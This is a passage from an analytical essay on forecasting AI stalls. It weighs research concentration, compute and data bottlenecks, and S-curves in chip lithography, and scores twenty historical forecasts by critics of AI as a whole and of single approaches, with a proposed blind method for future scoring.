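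The premise that researchers will move when an approach stalls is open to doubt. Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, examined 7.2 million computer science papers from 1990 to 2025. They measured how unevenly the papers' keywords were spread, on a scale from 0 for perfectly even to 1 for complete concentration. The figure had been roughly flat for decades, but it rose from 0.26 to 0.33 in the eight years after the transformer appeared in 2017. Of 919,000 moves by researchers between subfields, 54 percent were into AI. The people who moved were mostly in mid-career, while older researchers tended to stay. Lu and colleagues argue that each breakthrough attracts so many people that it uses up the variety of research from which the next one would have to come.

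Their data show that researchers move towards successful approaches, but don't directly show whether they would leave a failing one. If language models stalled, the rewards that now attract people to them would shrink. The measures are also indirect. Researchers who move into AI may not be moving into language models, and Lu and colleagues count as an "idea" any noun that appears in at least ten papers a year for two consecutive years. Despite the decline they describe, Epoch AI's *2025 impact report* (2026) found that progress on leading benchmarks sped up in 2025, helped by models trained to reason at length.

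A successor also doesn't need many people at first. Neural networks survived for decades with few supporters. But small groups make slow progress, so if nearly everyone in a field works on one method, the next may take a long time to arrive.

Even if all three premises are true, they don't establish how soon a replacement will arrive, so the conclusion needs a date. A whole technology can stall because going further isn't worth the drawbacks. *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* points out that flight got faster for decades and then stopped. The speed record for a piloted jet dates from 1976, and Concorde, which carried passengers at twice the speed of sound, retired in 2003 without a successor. Faster flight is physically possible, since rockets fly much faster, but too few passengers would pay for the fuel, and people on the ground objected to the noise.

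### Candidates for a shared bottleneck

To support a forecast that AI as a whole will stall, a shared bottleneck has to stop every approach, including ones nobody has tried yet, and not just slow down language models.

Computing power comes closest to being a need that every approach shares. In 2025, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* judged that growth in computing power, data, energy and investment could continue until 2030. It listed a change in investors' mood, tight regulation, and shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons that growth might not continue. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, more slowly than in the surge of 2023. At that rate, it would still grow by a factor of about 39 in four years. If it stopped growing, better algorithms would still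 bring some gains, as they did in the programs that Grace studied in 2013.

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimated that the largest training runs could grow by 2030 about as much as they had between GPT-2 and GPT-4, and that electric power, not the supply of chips, would limit them first. Larger data centres also take longer to build. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, xAI finished its 300-megawatt Colossus data centre in 122 days, but Meta's Hyperion, at more than 1,500 megawatts, was expected to take four to five years. Such delays would hold back any approach that depends on enormous data centres, but not one that needed much less power, such as the roughly 20 watts the brain runs on.

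A lack of data is mostly a problem for one approach, training on existing text. A forum comment, *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, suggests that text may already be too scarce for training runs on the scale of 2026, and will probably be much too scarce by 2028 to 2030. Programs that learn from their own attempts can avoid this shortage, as AlphaGo's successor did when it learned Go entirely by playing against itself. The shortage of reliable feedback on open-ended work may be harder to avoid, because it would affect any program that learns from experience.

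Dependence on one method is the most worrying of the four, though strictly it is not a bottleneck. It reduces the number of approaches that are really being tried. In the worked example, adding a 10 percent chance of a bottleneck raises the chance of a general stall from 24 to 32 percent, while cutting the number of approaches from four to two raises it from 24 to 49 percent. The concentration that Lu and colleagues found in 2026 therefore matters more than their indirect measures might suggest. The risk is greater because the same investors and companies pay for most of the alternatives. If language models disappointed them, they might not consider which other approaches deserved support.

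### S-curves in AI and in chip making

Many technologies follow an S-curve, improving slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as they near a limit. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) criticises Kurzweil's version of history, in which new technologies form "a cascade of S-curves", each steeper than the last.

A series of S-curves can look like steady growth until the last one levels off. Suppose three techniques multiply one another's effects, and each improves tenfold over five years and then stops. If each starts when the previous one stops, the total grows a thousandfold in fifteen years at a fairly even rate. An observer in year fourteen would see no sign of a slowdown, but growth would end a year later unless somebody had found a fourth technique.

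Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, applied this idea to METR's estimates of how long a task the leading models can complete. They first fitted a single S-curve to fifteen models. It matched the data much more closely than METR's exponential curve, and its inflection point, where growth starts to slow, fell in June 2025. Such a curve is at half its final height at that point, and the best models could then finish tasks of less than two hours, so it implied a ceiling of less than four hours. By late 2026 the best models were well past that ceiling, despite the S-curve's closer fit to the earlier data.

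Ge and colleagues also fitted a curve that multiplies two S-curves, one for an AI model's basic ability and one for its reasoning. They put the inflection points at November 2024 and June 2026 respectively. This version is harder to test, because progress can continue long after it begins to slow. But most of the famous mathematical results of 2026 came after June, which would be surprising if reasoning had started to level off. Ge and colleagues said they were not trying to make a rigorous forecast. Their more general point, that exponential growth may depend on a supply of new breakthroughs, is still sound.

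Chip making has the longest record of this kind. Manufacturers print circuits by shining light through a patterned mask onto a silicon wafer coated with a light-sensitive chemical, the resist. The smallest feature they can print is roughly

k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

where the numerical aperture measures the size of the lens, and k depends on the resist and on how well the manufacturer controls the process. Henderson (1994), in *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary*, describes how experts used this formula from 1977 onwards to predict that light would soon reach its limit. They thought that the shortest usable wavelength was about 0.24 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre), that the aperture could not exceed 0.167, and that k was about 1. This gave a limit of 1.44 micrometres.

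The formula was right, but the numbers in it could change. The limit on the aperture came partly from manufacturers, who wanted a depth of focus three times as large as the smallest feature. A larger aperture makes the image go out of focus sooner above and below the wafer. Once manufacturers had learned to manage with a depth of focus equal to the smallest feature, the largest acceptable aperture tripled to 0.5. Nikon and Canon found ways to make the larger lenses, and better resists lowered k.

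| Conditions | Aperture | k | Smallest feature at a wavelength of 0.24 micrometres |
|---|---|---|---|
| As experts assumed in the late 1970s | 0.167 | 1.0 | 1.44 micrometres |
| Larger lenses and less depth of focus | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.48 micrometres |
| The same, with the best laboratory resists and controls | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.24 micrometres |

When Henderson wrote, experts put the limit at about 0.2 micrometres and expected a replacement within three or four years. They were wrong again. By about 2010, shorter-wavelength lasers and a film of water between lens and wafer had lowered the limit to about 0.04 micrometres.

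Chips as a whole kept improving even though some individual techniques reached their limits, as the substitution argument predicts. The chipmaking machines that dominated the 1970s used mirrors, which were very hard to build with a numerical aperture above 0.167, and machines with glass lenses replaced them. Processor clock speeds levelled off in the mid-2000s because faster chips got too hot, so manufacturers put more processors on each chip instead.

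Critics who predicted the end of printing chips with light were wrong for decades, although they were criticising a single approach and had an equation to support them. They mistook what lenses, resists and users could do at the time for a limit of light itself. Critics of language models may have made a similar mistake when they treated the performance of a model that answers at once, without tools, as the limit of the approach. Even Kurzweil, who expected computing to speed up, predicted in 2001 that printing with light would stop getting finer by 2019. That year manufacturers began mass production with extreme ultraviolet light, which its developers had at first called soft X-rays, so a 1977 bet on X-rays could be called correct, though some forty years late.

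The comparison with AI fails in several ways. Chip makers had a formula that showed which quantities they could still improve, but there is no formula for what a language model would need in order to judge an open-ended research plan. Chip makers also agreed on what counted as progress, since smaller circuits run faster and cooler, whereas two AI models with nearly equal benchmark scores can differ widely at real work. And they paid for possible successors long before they needed them. IBM alone spent more than a billion dollars on X-ray printing, which the industry never adopted in the form IBM had planned. For most of its history, AI has had no comparable funding for alternatives, and neural networks had hardly any funding in their worst years.

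## How well the record supports the pattern

A count of the main forecasts gives little support to the common view that critics of single approaches to AI have forecast better than critics of AI as a whole, although the result depends on how one reads a few sentences from the 1960s. The same view holds that they have also done better than the experts who forecast an early end to printing chips with light. Those experts were wrong for decades, even though they too were criticising only one approach.

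### Twenty forecasts and their outcomes

The table scores each forecast as its author worded it. Forecasts about all digital computers count as field-wide. The table includes Dreyfus's 1965 paper only for what it said about non-formal tasks, such as translating ordinary language, because he was wrong about chess however his claims are interpreted.

| Author | Year | Scope | What would not happen | Horizon | Outcome |
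|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bar-Hillel | 1960 | Field-wide | Translation as good as the average translator's | None | Wrong |
| Taube | 1961 | Field-wide | Good translation | Never | Wrong |
| Dreyfus | 1965 | Field-wide | Success at non-formal tasks | None | Wrong |
| ALPAC | 1966 | Field-wide | Useful unedited translation of scientific text | Near future | Right |
| Levy | 1968 | Field-wide | A computer beating him in a chess match | 1978 | Right |
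| Minsky and Papert | 1969 | Multilayer networks | Much gain from adding layers | None | Wrong |
| Lighthill | 1972 | Field-wide | A general system that learns and handles a large knowledge base | 2000 | Right |
| 42 percent of surveyed computer scientists | 1972 | Field-wide | Human-level machines | 2022 | Right |
| McCarthy | 1974 | Better search | Master-level chess | None | Wrong |
| Minsky and Schank | 1984 | Expert-system techniques | Truly significant advances | None | Right |
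| Minsky and Papert | 1988 | Neural networks | Good results on problems of realistic size | None | Wrong |
| Kasparov | 1988 | Field-wide | A computer beating a grandmaster in a tournament | 2000 | Wrong |
| Dreyfus | 1992 | Symbolic AI | Intelligence built from written everyday facts | 2000 | Right |
| Hut | 1997 | Field-wide | A computer beating people at Go | About 2097 | Wrong |
| Marcus | 2018 | Deep learning alone | Much progress on everyday common sense | None | Wrong |
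| Marcus | 2018 | Deep learning alone | AGI | None | Open |
| LeCun | 2022 | Models trained on text | Knowing that an object moves with the table under it | Never | Wrong |
| Marcus | 2022 | Field-wide | Success at three tasks out of five | 2029 | Open |
| Landgrebe and Smith | 2022 | Field-wide | Open-ended conversation | Never | Wrong |
| Sutskever | 2024 | Pretraining | Pretraining continuing "as we know it" | None | Open |

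The record omits some well-known statements. Chomsky's and Pierce's remarks on statistical methods are barely forecasts, and LeCun's five-year forecast concerns the use of language models, not their capability. Hofstadter's chess forecast fits neither kind because it allowed any method but covered only dedicated chess programs. Marcus's forecast about scaling and LeCun's about accumulating errors have mixed outcomes and would count mostly as failures if included.

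### Two ways of counting

Three entries change if the forecasts are read charitably instead of literally, with each given the narrowest scope that the rest of its text can reasonably support. Dreyfus's 1965 forecast moves from the field-wide column, where it was wrong, to the single-approach column, where it was right about programs that follow hand-written rules. Bar-Hillel's moves the same way. Sutskever's stays in its column but changes from open to right, if he meant that adding more internet text would stop being the main source of progress.

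Other critics are harder to defend. Muehlhauser thinks a charitable reader could treat Taube's argument that computers lack intuition as an early version of Dreyfus's, but Taube also attacked machines that learn. Minsky and Papert's "sterile" sentence applies to deeper networks however people train them. A more generous judge could limit it to the training methods of 1969 and count it as another success for critics of single approaches.

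The next table leaves out forecasts that are still open.

| Reading | Single approach: right | Field-wide: right |
|---|---|---|
| As written | 2 of 7 | 4 of 10 |
| Charitable | 5 of 10 | 4 of 8 |
| As written, without forecasts about deep learning | 2 of 5 | 4 of 10 |
| Charitable, without forecasts about deep learning | 4 of 7 | 4 of 8 |

Critics of single approaches have no clear lead over critics of AI as a whole in any row. Their best result is 57 percent against 50, and moving one entry would put them behind. Leaving out deep learning improves their results only slightly.

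Whether a forecast was right depended more on which approach it criticized than on whether it covered one approach or AI as a whole. On a charitable reading, all four forecasts against hand-written rules were right, while four of the five settled forecasts about neural networks were wrong. The four forecasts against hand-written rules may all reflect the same fact, noticed by four sets of critics at different times, that nobody can write down enough of what people know.

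### Which critics people remember

People tend to remember critics of a single approach to AI more often when the approach later failed. Suppose 100 people criticise single approaches and half of them are right. If histories mention 60 percent of the critics who were right and 20 percent of those who were wrong, a reader will find 30 who were right and 10 who were wrong, and conclude that such critics are right three times out of four.

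A commenter on Armstrong's post *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* raised this problem, arguing that the study included Dreyfus because he had been partly right. Armstrong answered that the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth workshop is also famous, though it was very wrong. The commenter replied that outsiders who turn out to be right and experts who fail spectacularly both become famous, but cautious experts do not. Armstrong called this a very valid point but added that conference polls, which avoid the problem, also show overconfidence.

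Muehlhauser found a similar weakness in a widely used collection of 65 forecasts of human-level AI. Three groups supplied 46 of them: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. The compilers had ties to the futurists and to the website that published most of the interviews, and Muehlhauser thinks people with other contacts might have found quite different forecasts. He also suspects early AI scientists who expected slow progress had less reason to write about it.

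The twenty forecasts above come from histories and famous essays, so they have the same weakness. However, several are by critics of approaches that later succeeded. Finding more such critics would lower the success rate of forecasts about single approaches, which is already no higher than that of field-wide forecasts. The record of field-wide forecasts probably has the opposite bias, leaving out many that proved right. People repeat Kasparov's "No way" because he was wrong within months, but hardly anyone would quote a person who correctly said in 1988 that computers would not hold a conversation by 2000.

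Researchers can avoid this bias by collecting forecasts before anyone knows the outcome. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers forecasts made between June and October 2022 by 169 specialists and "superforecasters", people with proven records in forecasting. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers, including three about language models' scores on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that the specialists had given the actual results probabilities of 21.4, 25 and 43.5 percent. The superforecasters had given them only 9.3, 7.2 and 20.1 percent.

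An earlier group of forecasters did worse at predicting scores on the same mathematics test. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that they expected the best model to score 12.7 percent by June 2022, and many thought anything above 20 percent extremely unlikely. Google's Minerva scored about 50 percent that month.

Both groups forecast what AI would do by any method, and their deadlines were short. Their results support half of the common view, that doubts about AI in general tend to fail, at least in years of fast progress. The results are weaker evidence about stalls, because most of the forecasters expected scores to rise, but more slowly.

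### Scope chosen after the outcome

A more serious weakness of the charitable count is that most readers who narrow Dreyfus's claim already know that hand-written rules failed and neural networks succeeded. Armstrong and colleagues warn that hindsight makes past events look inevitable, and that people misremember their own failed predictions as correct. They advise anyone judging an old forecast to ignore everything that happened later, which is hard to do. Muehlhauser, who favours the narrow reading of Dreyfus, admits that he will never know what it is like to read Dreyfus's paper without knowing what happened over the next fifty years.

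People seldom reclassify a broad forecast as a narrow one once it has come true. But ALPAC had studied programs built on grammars and dictionaries, and Lighthill had studied symbolic programs, so a judge could call each a critic of one approach with almost as much reason as they could call Dreyfus one. Moving these two to the single-approach group changes the charitable count to 7 of 12 for single approaches and 2 of 6 for field-wide forecasts, which produces the familiar pattern without any new evidence.

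Dreyfus and Bar-Hillel both left some room for machines that learn, which supports the narrow reading that they doubted only one approach to AI. But Papert, replying to Dreyfus in 1968, took him to mean digital computers in general. Papert was a hostile reader, but he had the same text and no hindsight. The broader reading therefore seems better for Dreyfus, while Bar-Hillel's case is closer.

Recent critics also don't specify in advance how much of AI their forecasts cover or what would count as a stall. *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (2025) argues that every technology hits a wall, that scaling limits will force AI researchers to innovate, and that constraints do not end progress. The author can cite the wall if language models stall, or the innovation if they keep improving.

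### Time to fail

Seven of the eleven field-wide forecasts in this sample have a deadline, if ALPAC's "near future" counts, compared with one of the nine forecasts about single approaches. This makes it less likely that field-wide forecasts do badly simply because they run for longer. Among the settled field-wide forecasts, four of the six with a deadline were right, and all four without one were wrong. The common view fits critics who say "never" much better than critics who name a date.

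A fairer comparison treats every forecast as a claim of "not within twenty years" and leaves out those made too recently to check. Seven of the nine field-wide forecasts then count as right, and Kasparov's and Hut's count as wrong. Of the five about single approaches, Dreyfus's second and the one by Minsky and Schank count as right. McCarthy's counts as wrong. So does Minsky and Papert's first, because back-propagation had revived multilayer networks by 1989. Their 1988 warning is hard to score, because by 2008 networks were reading cheques but no one had yet shown what they could do on a much larger scale. Two or three of the five therefore count as right, which is no better than the field-wide record.

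Critics of single approaches also benefit when researchers abandon an approach, because few people then test its limits and a forecast that it will never succeed becomes fairly safe. Few groups now try to translate with a complete hand-written grammar, for example. Somebody is always working on AI as a whole, so every year new attempts test the forecast that the field will never succeed. It would therefore be better to measure how long a forecast has held in years of serious effort than in calendar years.

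However good the records are, there is good reason to expect a field-wide "never" to fail more often than one about a single approach. Armstrong and colleagues distinguish grind, which is progress that comes from more work and resources, from insight, which requires an unexpected idea. People can often estimate how long grind will take, but insight is much harder to predict. Writing in 2014, they gave the example of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, then still an open problem, as an insight that nobody could date. A critic who knows one method well may be able to judge what more grind will achieve, but a critic of the whole field also has to predict that nobody will have the right idea.

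### The stopped clock

When Armstrong put his study of Dreyfus online, one reader compared Dreyfus to a stopped clock, arguing that he said "never" to anything not trivially possible and so was bound to look good in a slow period. Another reader illustrated the point with an exercise from a machine learning class. If 75 percent of the cases belong to class A, a program that always answers "A" scores 75 percent, so a program has to beat that score to show it has learned anything. Dreyfus's defenders replied that he had been right in 1965 for largely the right reasons, when most experts disagreed, even if he was no prophet in general.

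Dreyfus expected some success, but only where computers were already doing well. For harder tasks, his forecasts were much the same as those of someone who always predicts failure, so his score doesn't show whether he was skilled or predicted failure out of habit. His reasons are better evidence of skill. He explained that Go programs needed a way to pick out promising moves before searching, and AlphaGo succeeded after its builders added one.

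A constant sceptic's accuracy depends largely on which questions are asked. *2025 in AI predictions* scores several optimistic forecasts for that year, including Elon Musk's that AI would probably be smarter than any single human. Another forecaster gave a 60 percent chance that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve one of the famous Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. The first forecast was mostly false and the second was false, so someone who always said no would have been right about both.

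Forecasts that AI as a whole would stall were much less accurate. Luu, in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, checked forecasts by Zitron, a prominent critic of the AI industry. In 2024 and 2025 Zitron repeatedly predicted that language models could not get much better, for example because the rate at which they invented facts was already about as low as it would ever get. The models kept improving. To avoid picking only the worst predictions, Luu had ChatGPT compile a list before reading the posts. Luu also excluded forecasts that were almost certain to come true, such as one that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money.

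A forecaster's score can depend heavily on the period in which the forecasts are tested. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the average of (p − x)², where p is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so a lower score is better. A sceptic who gives every advance a 5 percent chance scores 0.09 in a slow period, when one advance in ten happens, and 0.45 in a fast period, when half of them do. Someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25 in both periods, so the sceptic appears more accurate than that person in the slow period and less accurate in the fast one, even though the sceptic's forecasts are the same.

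The largest attempt to score one sceptic gave a more favourable result. In *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong*, davegoldblatt extracted 2,218 claims from 474 of Marcus's posts and had Claude and ChatGPT score them as of 2 March 2026. Marcus did best on specific technical criticisms. In a Hacker News discussion that frontpage republished, readers objected that no person had verified the verdicts. davegoldblatt conceded that having language models judge claims about language models is circular. Another reader complained that Marcus mixes safe claims, such as that language models make mistakes, with grand ones that nobody can test.

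That complaint points to the main problem with using the dataset to judge stall forecasts, which is that a true criticism of today's model may not apply to the next one. *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do* reports that in January 2020 Marcus listed easy problems that GPT-2 got wrong and called for investment in other approaches. GPT-3 solved most of them. Marcus then listed 15 problems that GPT-3 could not solve, and GPT-4 solved most of those. Marcus will therefore score well if judged on whether each model really failed, but poorly if judged on whether larger models would keep failing.

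### A sample and a blind coding procedure

A firmer answer would need a sample of forecasts that were not chosen for their fame. Researchers could select journals, magazines, conference panels and surveys from each decade since the 1950s, and collect every forecast in them that AI, or one approach to it, would fail to reach a given level of performance. They would need about 100 forecasts of each kind to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference, at the usual level of statistical significance, if one kind were right 60 percent of the time and the other 40 percent.

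Even 200 forecasts would contain less information than 200 independent ones, because many of them would make the same claim. AI has had only about eight main approaches, so the researchers should group forecasts by approach and task, and should probably add forecasts about other technologies, such as chip printing and aircraft.

One team would then classify the forecasts without knowing what happened. Armstrong and Sotala recommend hiding the author's name when the author is not an expert, or at least imagining that someone quite different, such as the Archbishop of Canterbury, wrote the prediction. These steps are not enough here, because anyone who reads the word "perceptron" knows roughly when the author was writing and what happened next. An assistant could replace the names of methods and tasks with letters, keep the surrounding text from the same year, and remove the date. At least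 two people would separately record each forecast's scope, bar, horizon and reason, and apply the escape test. Forecasts they disagreed on would go into a separate class instead of being dropped.

A second team would see only the bar and the deadline, and decide whether any system had reached that level, when, and by what method. The researchers would combine the two sets of answers only at the end. The second team would need strict rules, since judges of the same predictions can disagree widely. Kurzweil claims 86 percent accuracy for one set of his predictions, while Luu puts it at 7 percent.

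Good records of what AI could do are also scarce. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) began as an attempt to forecast milestones and became an audit of the evidence. It found that benchmarks sometimes changed scale between versions, that testing methods changed, and that many results came from a few sources. The second team would therefore do best to use events that leave a clear record, such as a match, a proof or a repeatable test.

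The researchers should score every forecast after ten, twenty and forty years, and compare it with a forecast that nothing will happen. Fixed dates would also stop them from declaring a result too soon. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) says that AI progress has so far continued past every predicted plateau, but one of its two examples is a projection that training will use up the stock of public text between 2026 and 2032. That period has only just begun, so the projection could still prove correct.

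People who classify old forecasts know how the history of AI went, so they can never be completely blind to the outcomes, as they could be with new forecasts. If researchers asked critics today to state a scope, a threshold, a probability and a date, nobody would have to guess later what the critics had meant. The first ten-year forecasts could be scored at the end of 2036.
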